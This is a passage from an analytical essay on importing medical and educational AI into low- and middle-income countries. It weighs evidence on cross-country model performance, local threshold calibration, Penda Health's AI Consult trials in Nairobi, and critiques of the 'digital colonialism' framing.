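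The locally trained models support this suspicion. The model from Ho Chi Minh City reached only 0.664 in its own hospital, well short of 0.8, and foreign origin cannot explain the low score. Either the task was harder there or the training set of fewer than 1,000 patients was too small.

The other paper by Yang and colleagues helps to choose between these explanations. They trained models on British and Vietnamese patients together instead of adapting a finished model. Vietnamese patients made up only 2.6% of the training data, but one type of model, XGBoost, reached an AUROC of 0.836 in Ho Chi Minh City, close to its British scores of 0.859 to 0.909. The two papers' figures are not strictly comparable, because in this one the researchers used more measurements and tested on a random fifth of the patients, which is usually easier than testing on later arrivals. Still, the result shows a model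 can rank these very sick patients fairly well after learning from about 1,100 of them.

Even so, the shared threshold worked badly. In Ho Chi Minh City, it caught 99% of COVID-19 cases but also flagged 84% of patients without the disease. Of the patients it flagged, 79% had COVID-19, compared with 75% of all patients at the hospital. The researchers also tried deleting the measurements that differed most between countries. Removing temperature improved their neural network's performance in Ho Chi Minh City from 0.723 to 0.768, but removing breathing rate worsened it because breathing rate was also the most informative measurement.

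A better design would score the model separately on patients at the new hospital who resemble those in the training data, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes. In its tests, the usual method showed a drop in performance at four hospitals, which researchers would often blame on the model, but the matched comparison led to different conclusions. Applying this comparison to the Vietnamese data might show how much of the fall in performance came from the severity of the cases.

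### An American model of schoolchildren

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, avoid the problem of specialised hospitals by using national samples of students. Their data come from the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey that tests students and asks about their homes, schools and attitudes. They trained a model on American students to identify the top tenth in science, then applied it to about 460,000 students in 65 countries.

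They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. The model scored 71.6% in the United States, 74% in Sweden and 50% in Indonesia. Across all 65 countries, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education. Models that the researchers trained on each country's own students were as accurate in poorer countries as in richer ones, which is strong evidence against the idea that students in poor countries are harder to predict.

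The design rules out one kind of shift, because the model looked for the top tenth within each country and the outcome was therefore equally common everywhere. But the treatment of missing answers probably exaggerated the decline. When a student left a question blank, Li and colleagues gave the American model the median American answer. An Indonesian girl who skipped the question about books at home was therefore treated as a typical American on that question. Countries also differed in which questions they asked, and only 53 of the 65 shared a common set of 208. If a country left a question out, all its students would have received the same American answer, which does not help distinguish strong students from weak ones. The local models were trained on local data and also had their gaps filled from it, and the comparison cannot separate these two advantages over the American model.

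Li and colleagues defend the choice as realistic, since someone who imports a model may know nothing about the local distribution of answers. That is a fair reason if the aim is to measure the harm from careless importing, but less so if it is to test whether American patterns hold abroad, because a ministry could easily fill the gaps with its own students' medians, without any exam results. The effect depends on how many answers were missing. In the American data, an average of about 5.5% were missing per question, and at that rate the effect would probably be modest.

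A second reason for caution about the 50% in Indonesia is that a model that flags nobody would also score 50%, the average of a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. If the American model associated top performance with American levels of books, computers and parental education, it may have flagged very few Indonesian students while still ranking them tolerably. Li and colleagues' supplementary results suggest this. When they changed the task to finding the top half of students, sensitivity was lower in countries with lower human development but specificity was higher, as it would be if the model flagged too few students there. AUROC was also lower in those countries, so the ranking did get worse, though AUROC's correlation with development was weaker. The threshold for flagging students therefore probably explains part of the failure.

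The best evidence that the relation P(*y* | *x*) really differs between countries comes from another part of the study. Li and colleagues trained a separate model in each of the 53 countries and compared the weights. American medians could not affect these models. The weights of nearly a third of the factors changed significantly with a country's level of development, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Ambition and enjoyment of science were strong predictors in the United States but mattered less in poorer countries, where having eaten dinner mattered more. Changing the threshold could not correct for these differences. A ministry would need its own data, and Li and colleagues point out that surveys as thorough as PISA are rare and expensive in poorer countries.

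### Chest X-rays, anaemia and dengue

Later studies make the contrast between rich and poor countries look less sharp. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) trained two models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, an American government hospital. They tested the models at the NIH Clinical Center, at Stanford Hospital in California and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

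On the Vietnamese X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for one model and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the other. At Stanford it fell slightly. The researchers think that better labels explain some of the rise. Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, with many errors, which can cause a correct prediction to be counted as wrong. For the Vietnamese set, five radiologists had agreed on each label. That set also contained only adults X-rayed in the standard frontal position. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that American models generally stop working in Vietnam, but because of these differences, they do not show that the models work better there than at home.

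Thresholds did not transfer reliably, and the worst failure occurred between the two American sites. With the threshold from the NIH, one model's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) dropped from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, where it found about one case in 121. The model still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Some thresholds became more sensitive after the move. In Hanoi, one model caught 45% of lung scarring cases, up from 20% at the NIH. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should reset thresholds on a local sample before they use such a model.

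They also tested the popular shortcut of showing doctors a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model, in the hope that doctors will notice when the model is wrong. The heatmaps for wrong answers usually looked as plausible as those for right ones, so a hospital cannot rely on them in place of local testing.

Models can also perform poorly in a new country when no rich country is involved. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, predicted anaemia in 68,856 young children from 16 low- and middle-income countries, including Ghana, Haiti, Jordan and Malawi. Models trained and tested in the same country mostly had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.76. When models were trained on 15 countries and tested on the remaining one, the range fell to between 0.58 and 0.69. Models trained on a single country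 gave more erratic results, and the weakest did worse than guessing in some other countries. A model from one country could work in a second even when a model from the second failed in the first. Models trained only on data from Armenia or Jordan did especially poorly in the other countries.

The children's country affected model performance far more than the type of model did. Even local models did poorly in Liberia and Sierra Leone, which qualifies Li and colleagues' more hopeful finding that local data produce equally good models everywhere. Local data can help only to the extent that the survey asks about things that predict the outcome.

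*Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*, a study of dengue, found the same problem between two nearby countries. Models from Vietnam had AUROCs 11% to 17% lower in Thailand, depending on the outcome, and tended to underestimate the risk to Thai children. Yet some models perform almost as well in poorer countries as in the rich countries they came from. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries*, a review, reports a consistent but often small decline in performance. In one of its examples, the AUROC of a model of drug response fell from 0.996 to 0.980 when researchers applied it to patients in Guangdong, China.

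A comparison of tuberculosis software comes closest to testing whether foreign origin matters in itself. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran 12 commercial products on the X-rays of 774 South Africans. The two best were Lunit, from South Korea, with an AUROC near 0.9, and Nexus, which a South African company sells but which uses a model from Google. RADIFY, by the South African firm Envisionit, scored below 0.8 and was among the weakest. Twelve products are too few for a general rule, and a product's country of origin doesn't reliably show whose X-rays its makers trained it on. But a South African clinic that had chosen RADIFY on the principle of buying local would have missed more tuberculosis, or sent more healthy people for tests, than one that had chosen Lunit or Nexus.

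This evidence fits well with the view that the fault lies in data and testing. Models lose accuracy when moved between American hospitals or between neighbouring middle-income countries, and local data usually help. Moves from rich countries to poor ones may still do more damage on average. Nobody has taken a random sample of imported tools to find out, and researchers can only test models in hospitals that keep usable records, which are probably not the ones where an imported model would perform worst.

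### What local repair takes

The easiest repair is to change the threshold, the score at which the software refers someone for further testing. In Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières screened people for tuberculosis with Dutch software that scores each X-ray from 0 to 100. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose its threshold. They ran the software on 641 X-rays from the months before it was introduced, when radiologists had sent 35% of people for a laboratory test. A threshold of 27 would have sent the same share. The team started at 25 to miss fewer cases, then raised the threshold to 28 after two weeks because the laboratory could handle only about 30 referrals a day. Eight months later they raised it to 32.

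The work required old X-rays, a spreadsheet and regular conversations with the laboratory. It could have been more rigorous. People with low scores and no symptoms did not normally give a sample, so the team could not know how many more cases they missed each time they raised the threshold. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a stricter method, but Carnimeo and colleagues say it amounts to a full research study, which some screening programmes could not manage. The WHO sets no universal threshold for such software and, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, recommends local calibration and continued monitoring instead.

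Retraining a model takes more data and labour, and the amount varies enormously. In the anaemia study, a general-purpose model called TabPFN, which learns from a handful of examples without a separate round of training, beat the conventional methods when a country had fewer than about 200 records. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* describes a far more demanding case, a model that finds cases of self-harm in emergency nurses' notes. To perform as well at a second hospital as at the first, the model needed six years of local notes, which the researchers estimated would take 6,320 hours of work to gather, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Nurses' notes are full of local habits and abbreviations, so this may be an unusually hard case, but few district hospitals could spare the staff.

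Yang and colleagues say that so little of their training data came from Vietnam because the country's hospitals had only recently begun to keep registries, and staff typed patients' records into them by hand. Someone who blames the data for a model's failure therefore still has to say who will pay to collect better data.

### The critics' reply

Critics of imported AI can accept nearly all of this and still object that accuracy does not address who chose what the model predicts. In the Vietnamese study, for example, Yang and colleagues note that doctors in Vietnam have usually made the diagnosis by the time a patient moves to intensive care, so a model that diagnoses COVID-19 at that stage may be redundant. They see more use for it when patients first arrive. Even an AUROC of 1 would not make the model useful to the intensive care ward, and someone who works there has to point out the problem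 because no amount of local data would reveal it.

The pneumonia model shows how better data can entrench a mistake. Fletcher and colleagues say that it predicted the wrong thing, because a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how severe an infection is, and the probability of death is a poor measure of severity when some patients survive only because of early care. They think a lung specialist could have caught the error at the design stage. More records from the same hospitals would have made the model's predictions of death more precise without making its advice safer.

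Setting a threshold involves a similar choice. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes it as a decision for the screening programme that reflects local priorities as well as technical considerations. In Manila, people on site made that decision, which suggests that importing a tool need not mean importing its makers' values, at least where the software gives a score and lets users choose the cut-off. They could not, however, change what the software looked for in the X-rays.

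The reply is good, but it concedes a lot. If the objection is to who chose the target, then a model's poor accuracy in Ghana is not evidence of colonial power, since a model can also lose accuracy when it moves from one American hospital to another. A model with a locally chosen target still needs local tests. A ministry that commissions a model for its own problem can still get one that misses a third of its patients, and it will find this out only by checking the model's results against what happened to the patients.

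## The case for importing AI where services are scarce

A ministry that checks a model's predictions against patient outcomes still has to decide what counts as good enough. Supporters of the access-first view would compare the model with the care those patients get now. A tool that misses a third of cancers would be a poor replacement for a specialist in Boston, but it could be a great improvement in a district where nobody looks for cancer.

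### Comparing a tool with present care

The argument starts from the shortage of staff. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of doctors in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts the region's shortfall of health workers at about 5.6 million. No government can train its share of them quickly. Supporters argue that a ministry that turns down an imperfect foreign tool to wait for a better local one should also count the people who will stay ill or die in the meantime when the tool would have helped them.

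More clinics would solve only part of the problem. According to Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Often the person who saw them had little training, no time or no senior colleague to ask.

Importing a general model also spares a poor country most of the cost of building one. A large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can answer questions or comment on documents. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, point out that many front-line health workers keep no records, so there is no data to train a local model on. A general model might help these workers "out of the box". Users can adapt it by writing the national treatment guidelines into its instructions, which takes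 far less data than retraining.

Foreign firms and donors make this argument, and so do people in the importing countries. In *Primary care in Kenya*, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, call the city an ideal place for software that advises clinicians. In rich countries most clinicians are specialists and the software has little to add, whereas less specialised staff in Nairobi treat almost everything. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says her team may see five or six patients an hour. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how an AI alert made her listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who she had thought had a cold. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice useful about half the time.

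In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, where the government is a partner. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said the aim was to lighten health workers' load, improve care and reach more patients (AJMC, 2026). Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the announcement came about a year after the United States shut down its foreign aid agency, USAID. Care may be getting worse at clinics that have lost their donor.

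In Reuters' *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026), Bill Gates says AI "can be a gamechanger in expanding access to quality care" where health workers are scarce. He has also argued most strongly against delay. In July he told an audience in Rwanda that Africa should have the technology from the early stages of its development, because waiting until rich countries have benefited would widen the health gap, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026).

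Van Kessel, Carter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* that early use can turn poorer countries into testing grounds for tools that companies design for richer ones. The same pilot could be called a benefit or an experiment. Which it is depends on who oversees it, whether patients can refuse, and whether they end up better off.

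For years supporters had little evidence on that last point. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity in Oncology* (Istasy, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found 58 articles on using AI to reduce disparities in cancer care, nearly all about low- and middle-income countries. Forty-three of the articles made no comparison with existing care. A more recent review, *Between the hype and harm* (Tapera and Mgutshini, 2026), covers 23 sources on AI and health equity in sub-Saharan Africa, only four of them empirical studies. The best recent evidence comes from Penda's clinics.

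### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, provide most primary care in Kenya. At Penda they type their notes into an electronic record. A tool called AI Consult reads the notes in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before going on but can still overrule.

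Penda developed AI Consult with the company that supplies its record system. Its advice comes from OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. Penda's staff wrote the instructions, which describe local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own procedures. They also decided what should set off a red warning, and relaxed the rule for gaps in a patient's history after finding that it interrupted clinicians too often. People in Nairobi chose the problem and ran the installation, while OpenAI controlled the training data and the model. That is much more local control than the hospital in Ghana had over its mammogram reader.

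*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main study period, from March 1. Its first two columns were calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits it took to avoid one error.

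| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The results without the tool strongly support the access-first comparison. If the graders were right, more than half the patients at a well-run private chain left with a treatment plan that contained a meaningful error. But the graders often disagreed. When two of them assessed the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

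OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who graded the notes, and took part in the analysis. Most of the other researchers worked for Penda. Random assignment and blind grading make it harder for these interests to affect the result, but the two organisations were still studying their own product.

The gains also took much local work. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached clinicians who ignored warnings and sent each of them a comparison with their colleagues. A clinic that only installs the software would probably get results closer to those of the first month.

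Penda had already raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple decision trees to its records, alongside other efforts to raise quality, and the increase came within a year. The decision trees covered only some common conditions, so they could not replace AI Consult, but a ministry with little money might do well to try the simpler software first.

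Visits were also longer for clinicians with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. If clinicians are busy all day, they would see about a fifth fewer patients, a serious drawback for a tool meant to relieve scarcity. A later trial at Penda found a median of 11 minutes both with and without the tool, so the extra time may not be permanent.

### Whether patients did better

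The 2025 study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also mislead. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had come for a medicine and got one.

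Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to measure patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients there between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and Kenyan family doctors judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included symptoms that sent a patient back to a clinic, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

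Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. Adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is too favourable because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

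A supporter can still use this result to argue for the tool. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the estimate held for all of them, the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year, with a range from 5,200 prevented to 400 added. At 4 cents per patient, the model would cost $16,000. Most of these failures would be lingering illnesses rather than deaths, but few health programmes are so cheap. However, the 4 cents cover only the use of the model, not the computers, the record system or the coaching.

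The trial was too small to settle whether the tool reduces failures. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and few general-purpose tools achieve that much. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, announced Horizon 1000 five months before the results came out. A funder who thinks delay will lead to deaths may see no reason to wait. But if a programme reaches 1,000 clinics without a comparison group, researchers will lose an unusually good chance to find out whether such tools work.

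Some other measures did improve. Kenyan family doctors gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the management of high blood pressure hardly changed.

The tool could also cause harm. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of it. They had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes. The AI's advice contained something potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the clinician adopted at least part of it. The advice also reduced or removed an existing risk in 118 visits. By this count the tool did more good than harm, though clinicians accepted bad advice more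 readily than they let good advice correct their mistakes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the bad advice.

Penda's clinics are urban and private, with electronic records, regular audits and trained clinicians in every room. The AI Consult trial therefore tested whether an imported model can improve existing care. It does not provide evidence about villages with no clinic, where the access argument is most appealing. The results could also understate what newer models can do, since the trial used GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's strongest model for health when the trial ended.

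### What doctors saw in Kano

Most of the favorable evidence from Nairobi comes from doctors who read notes. A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt that better notes mean better care. It took place at two private clinics in the city of Kano, with funding from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. Community health workers with three years of training examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

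The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the plan for tests and prescriptions towards the doctor's plan as away from it. Health workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

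Laboratory tests supported the doctors at the clinic. The model's advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to order needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not lead them to detect significantly more disease.

The results from Nairobi and Kano are compatible. In Nairobi the graders judged care only from the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. A fuller note can look like better care even if the patient gets the same tablets. The 16% and 13% reductions may still be real, because the Kano model had different instructions and its users had less training. The researchers in Kano also taught health workers to treat the advice as possibly flawed, whereas Penda coached its clinicians to act on warnings. But the Kano results mean that graded notes are weak evidence that delay leads to deaths.

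Evidence from Rwanda, where Horizon 1000 begins, is at an earlier stage. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record community health workers' consultations in two districts and assess how useful a model's advice would be. The study is observational, so it cannot show whether that advice would help patients recover sooner.

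### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

The case for access is stronger for software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The task is narrow, and many districts have an X-ray machine but no radiologist. Clinics use the software only to select people for a laboratory test, so a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary test rather than months of unnecessary treatment. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that screening programmes could use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

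In a randomized trial published the same year, MacPherson and colleagues measured how long patients in Blantyre, Malawi, waited for tuberculosis treatment. Adults who came to a clinic with a cough received either the usual care or an HIV test and an X-ray that software read on the spot. Among those who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was about 11 days with the usual care and one day with the HIV test and X-ray. Few patients had tuberculosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the HIV test may explain part of it. Still, the trial compared a foreign tool with what the clinic would otherwise have done, which is the comparison that supporters ask for.

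Foreign models also outperformed a local one in the South African comparison of 12 products. In Manila, however, the laboratory's capacity limited how many patients could benefit.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google ran into similar limits some years earlier with a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thai nurses were photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google's model was meant to give an answer in minutes. In a test on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, it had identified 97% of cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders.

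Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use the model in 11 clinics and published their findings in 2020. Most clinics had no room they could darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and many photographs came out dim or blurred. In the first six months the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. A patient with a rejected image had to visit a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet held up the queue, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened that day from about 200 to 100. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long and perhaps pointless journey.

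The earlier test had not accounted for lighting, internet connections or travel to the hospital, though none of these made the model less accurate on clear photographs. Google's team later arranged for specialists to review rejected images before anyone sent the patient to the hospital.

Later results were more encouraging. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on 7,651 patients whom nurses had screened with the model at nine Thai sites. The model detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists, and had about the same rate of false alarms. Google has since licensed it to companies in Thailand and India. The Thai case is therefore evidence against launching a tool carelessly, and fairly good evidence for importing one and then fixing what goes wrong.

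### When a clinic can follow up only 150 people

A hypothetical district illustrates the problem of limited capacity. Of its 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease, and present care finds 40 of them. An imported tool flags 245 patients, of whom 65 have the disease and 180 do not. Judged by the number of sick patients it flags, the tool is much better than present care.

Each flagged person needs a confirmatory test, and the clinic can do only 150. If staff choose 150 of the 245 flagged people at random, they can expect to find about 40 sick patients (65 × 150/245). The clinic will then have bought a tool and recalled about 110 healthy people without finding any more disease than before.

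| Confirmatory tests available | Sick patients found | Change from present care |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 13 fewer |
| 150 | 40 | None |
| 200 | 53 | 13 more |
| 245 | 65 | 25 more |

Beyond 150 tests, the clinic finds about one more sick patient for every four extra tests. A donor with a fixed budget should therefore compare the price of the software with the price of laboratory staff. Distance matters as much as laboratory capacity. If the clinic could test all 245 people but four in ten stayed at home because the journey was too long or expensive, it would find 39 sick patients.

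Most such tools give each patient a score, so instead of choosing at random, the clinic could raise the threshold until the tool flags only 150 people. If these included 52 of the sick, the clinic would find 12 more patients than it does now, with the same laboratory and staff. The team in Manila did roughly this when it raised its threshold to match its laboratory's capacity. The example assumes that the confirmatory test is always right and that the tool replaces present care, so a real clinic would have to check both assumptions.

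### Benefit now and dependence later

Critics can accept that a tool helps patients today and still object to its longer-term consequences. In *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026) accept the figures of 16% and 13% for AI Consult but argue that Kenya gained no ownership of the model, no control over how it reasons and no share in its commercial value. If clinics come to rely on it, OpenAI could raise the price or withdraw it, and clinicians might by then have lost some of the skill to work without it. Agweyu and colleagues also mention this loss of skill as a risk.

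Part of the criticism looks mistaken. Kakraba and colleagues write that patient data from Nairobi went to train OpenAI's models. Korom and colleagues describe a general model that Penda guided with written instructions and did not train on its patients' data. Researchers at OpenAI did analyse patient records, after Penda had removed names and other identifiers. Whether the company may use such records for anything else depends on the contract.

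Those who put access first answer that dependence is a reason to bargain over terms, and that refusing the tool also harms patients, who have no say in the decision. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda can replace GPT-4o with another company's model and keep its own instructions, thresholds and records. They also found signs that clinicians were learning. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. A clinic could protect these skills by having staff occasionally work without the tool.

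Changing supplier protects a clinic against a sudden price rise, but if every good alternative is also foreign, the clinic still depends on a foreign supplier. Some who want wider use of AI in African health care draw a different conclusion. The chairman of the Africa HealthTech Summit in Kigali says that Africa must build AI, according to the headline of his interview with allAfrica, *Nsengimana* (2026).

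The more patients gain from an imported AI system, the more a health ministry should be willing to depend on its supplier. X-ray software can get a tuberculosis patient treated days earlier in a town with no radiologist, and a ministry could reasonably accept a foreign supplier for that. Before clinics come to rely on an AI assistant that has so far improved clinicians' notes more clearly than patients' health, the ministry has good reason to ask for a larger trial and the right to end the contract.

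## Objections to calling it colonialism

Some writers think "colonialism" is the wrong word for imported AI, because no foreign power forces a ministry to buy it. Others object that the word hides the choices Africans make, that it doesn't fit Chinese suppliers or local rulers well, or that it is too broad to explain anything. Someone could accept all these objections and still think African clinics rely too heavily on OpenAI.

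### Conquest and forced rule

In *Beyond Digital Colonialism*, a conference abstract, Oluwakorede Ajibona of the University of Kansas calls the concept of digital colonialism imprecise and counterproductive. Ajibona disputes the claim that Western technological dominance continues territorial rule, and leaves aside Couldry and Mejias's theory that turning life into data is itself colonial. Ajibona thinks that states are negotiating over AI, and that this is not "a replay of nineteenth-century imperialism".

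Under colonial rule, an African who refused to pay a hut tax could lose her cattle or her freedom, and she could not vote the governor out. A ministry that refuses OpenAI's model, by contrast, loses a service. Birhane concedes that the older colonialism used force and the new one does not, but still calls both colonialism. Using the word for both conquest and bad purchasing decisions risks understating the violence of conquest.

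Mohamed and colleagues answer this objection by dividing decolonisation into two tasks. Territorial decolonisation dissolved colonial rule, while structural decolonisation, which they consider unfinished, would undo colonial patterns in economics, language and thought. Salami makes a similar point in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, writing that most of Africa has gained independence from traditional colonial rule but that "another form of colonial rule" still dominates. On this view, the absence of soldiers does not count against calling an arrangement colonial. But a critic still has to show that the particular arrangement grew out of colonial rule.

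A critic could also point out that colonial rule did not always begin with an invasion. In the 1880s the Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm, collected treaties from local rulers and then governed much of what is now Nigeria under a royal charter. So a signed contract doesn't prove that the weaker party was free. But the example also supports the objection to the term "colonialism", because the company had its own courts and armed police, while an AI company cannot jail a minister for buying from a competitor.

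Economic pressure may be enough to make a relationship colonial, even without police. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 warning by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied most of their AI software, China or the United States, and become its "economic dependent". But many objectors would prefer to call this dependence rather than colonialism.

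The objection from force is therefore strong against the claim that imported AI is literally colonialism, but much weaker against the claim that today's inequalities descend from colonial ones.

### African choices

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò of Cornell University makes the best-known case that talk of decolonisation belittles Africans. His book *Against Decolonisation* (2022) is about politics, language and philosophy, not AI. Táíwò supports decolonisation in the sense of a colony becoming self-governing, but rejects the demand that former colonies give up every idea, language or institution with a colonial past. He argues that people who make this demand treat colonialism as the cause of nearly everything in Africa since, and treat Africans who adopted liberal democracy or wrote novels in English as if they had not known what they were doing.

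Ajibona similarly argues that African states actively negotiate digital partnerships to advance their own plans for modernisation, and that the language of colonialism reduces this to a moral binary. Ajibona also fears that such language could provoke "reactionary nationalism" or lead countries to withdraw from new technology. Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke are more sympathetic to the critics. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), they credit what they call the anti-colonial frame with exposing who owns AI and who profits from it. But they think it can "externalize agency too completely", placing all the important decisions outside Africa.

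AI enthusiasts make the same mistake as critics who overlook what local people do and want. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola told The Republic (2025) that people too often discuss technology in Africa as something that fixes things without African people doing anything. A donor who promises that AI will rescue a health system may forget to ask nurses what they want, as may a critic who thinks AI will colonise it.

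Táíwò's criticism applies to some decolonial writing more than to the rest. Mohamed and colleagues describe several views of decolonisation. One is to reject imitation of the West in all aspects of life, which they illustrate with the novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who wanted to end the dominance of English in teaching. Táíwò criticises Ngũgĩ on this question. Another view is to keep existing knowledge and make room for alternatives. A Ugandan engineer who adapts a foreign model to Luganda would go against only the first view.

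A better reply is that people can choose freely among options that someone else has set. Bulelani Jili (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, draws on research in Kenya to argue that African states do negotiate and shape technology, but within limits they did not choose. In his example, Kenya's government presents courses in AI and data science as a route to independence, yet the courses bring global technology firms into public institutions and prepare people mostly for the lower-paid end of the industry. The policy may leave the country more dependent even though its government chose it.

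It also matters who made the choice. A minister can agree to a system that citizens never discussed, and a worker can accept a job because there is no other. De Vries, a researcher interviewed for the University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), says data workers in Kenya need proper protection and psychological support, but that the jobs also bring income where alternatives are scarce. The article calls big technology companies "technological empires", a phrase that doesn't fit her account well, though her account hardly excuses the companies.

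### Chinese suppliers and local rulers

The World Bank still classifies China as an upper-middle-income country. According to Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group*, its income per person was $14,230 in this year's update, $145 below the high-income threshold. By this measure, when Kenya buys Chinese AI, one middle-income country is buying from another. If China crosses the threshold next July, the same software will count as an import from a rich country, even if nothing about the software or Kenya has changed.

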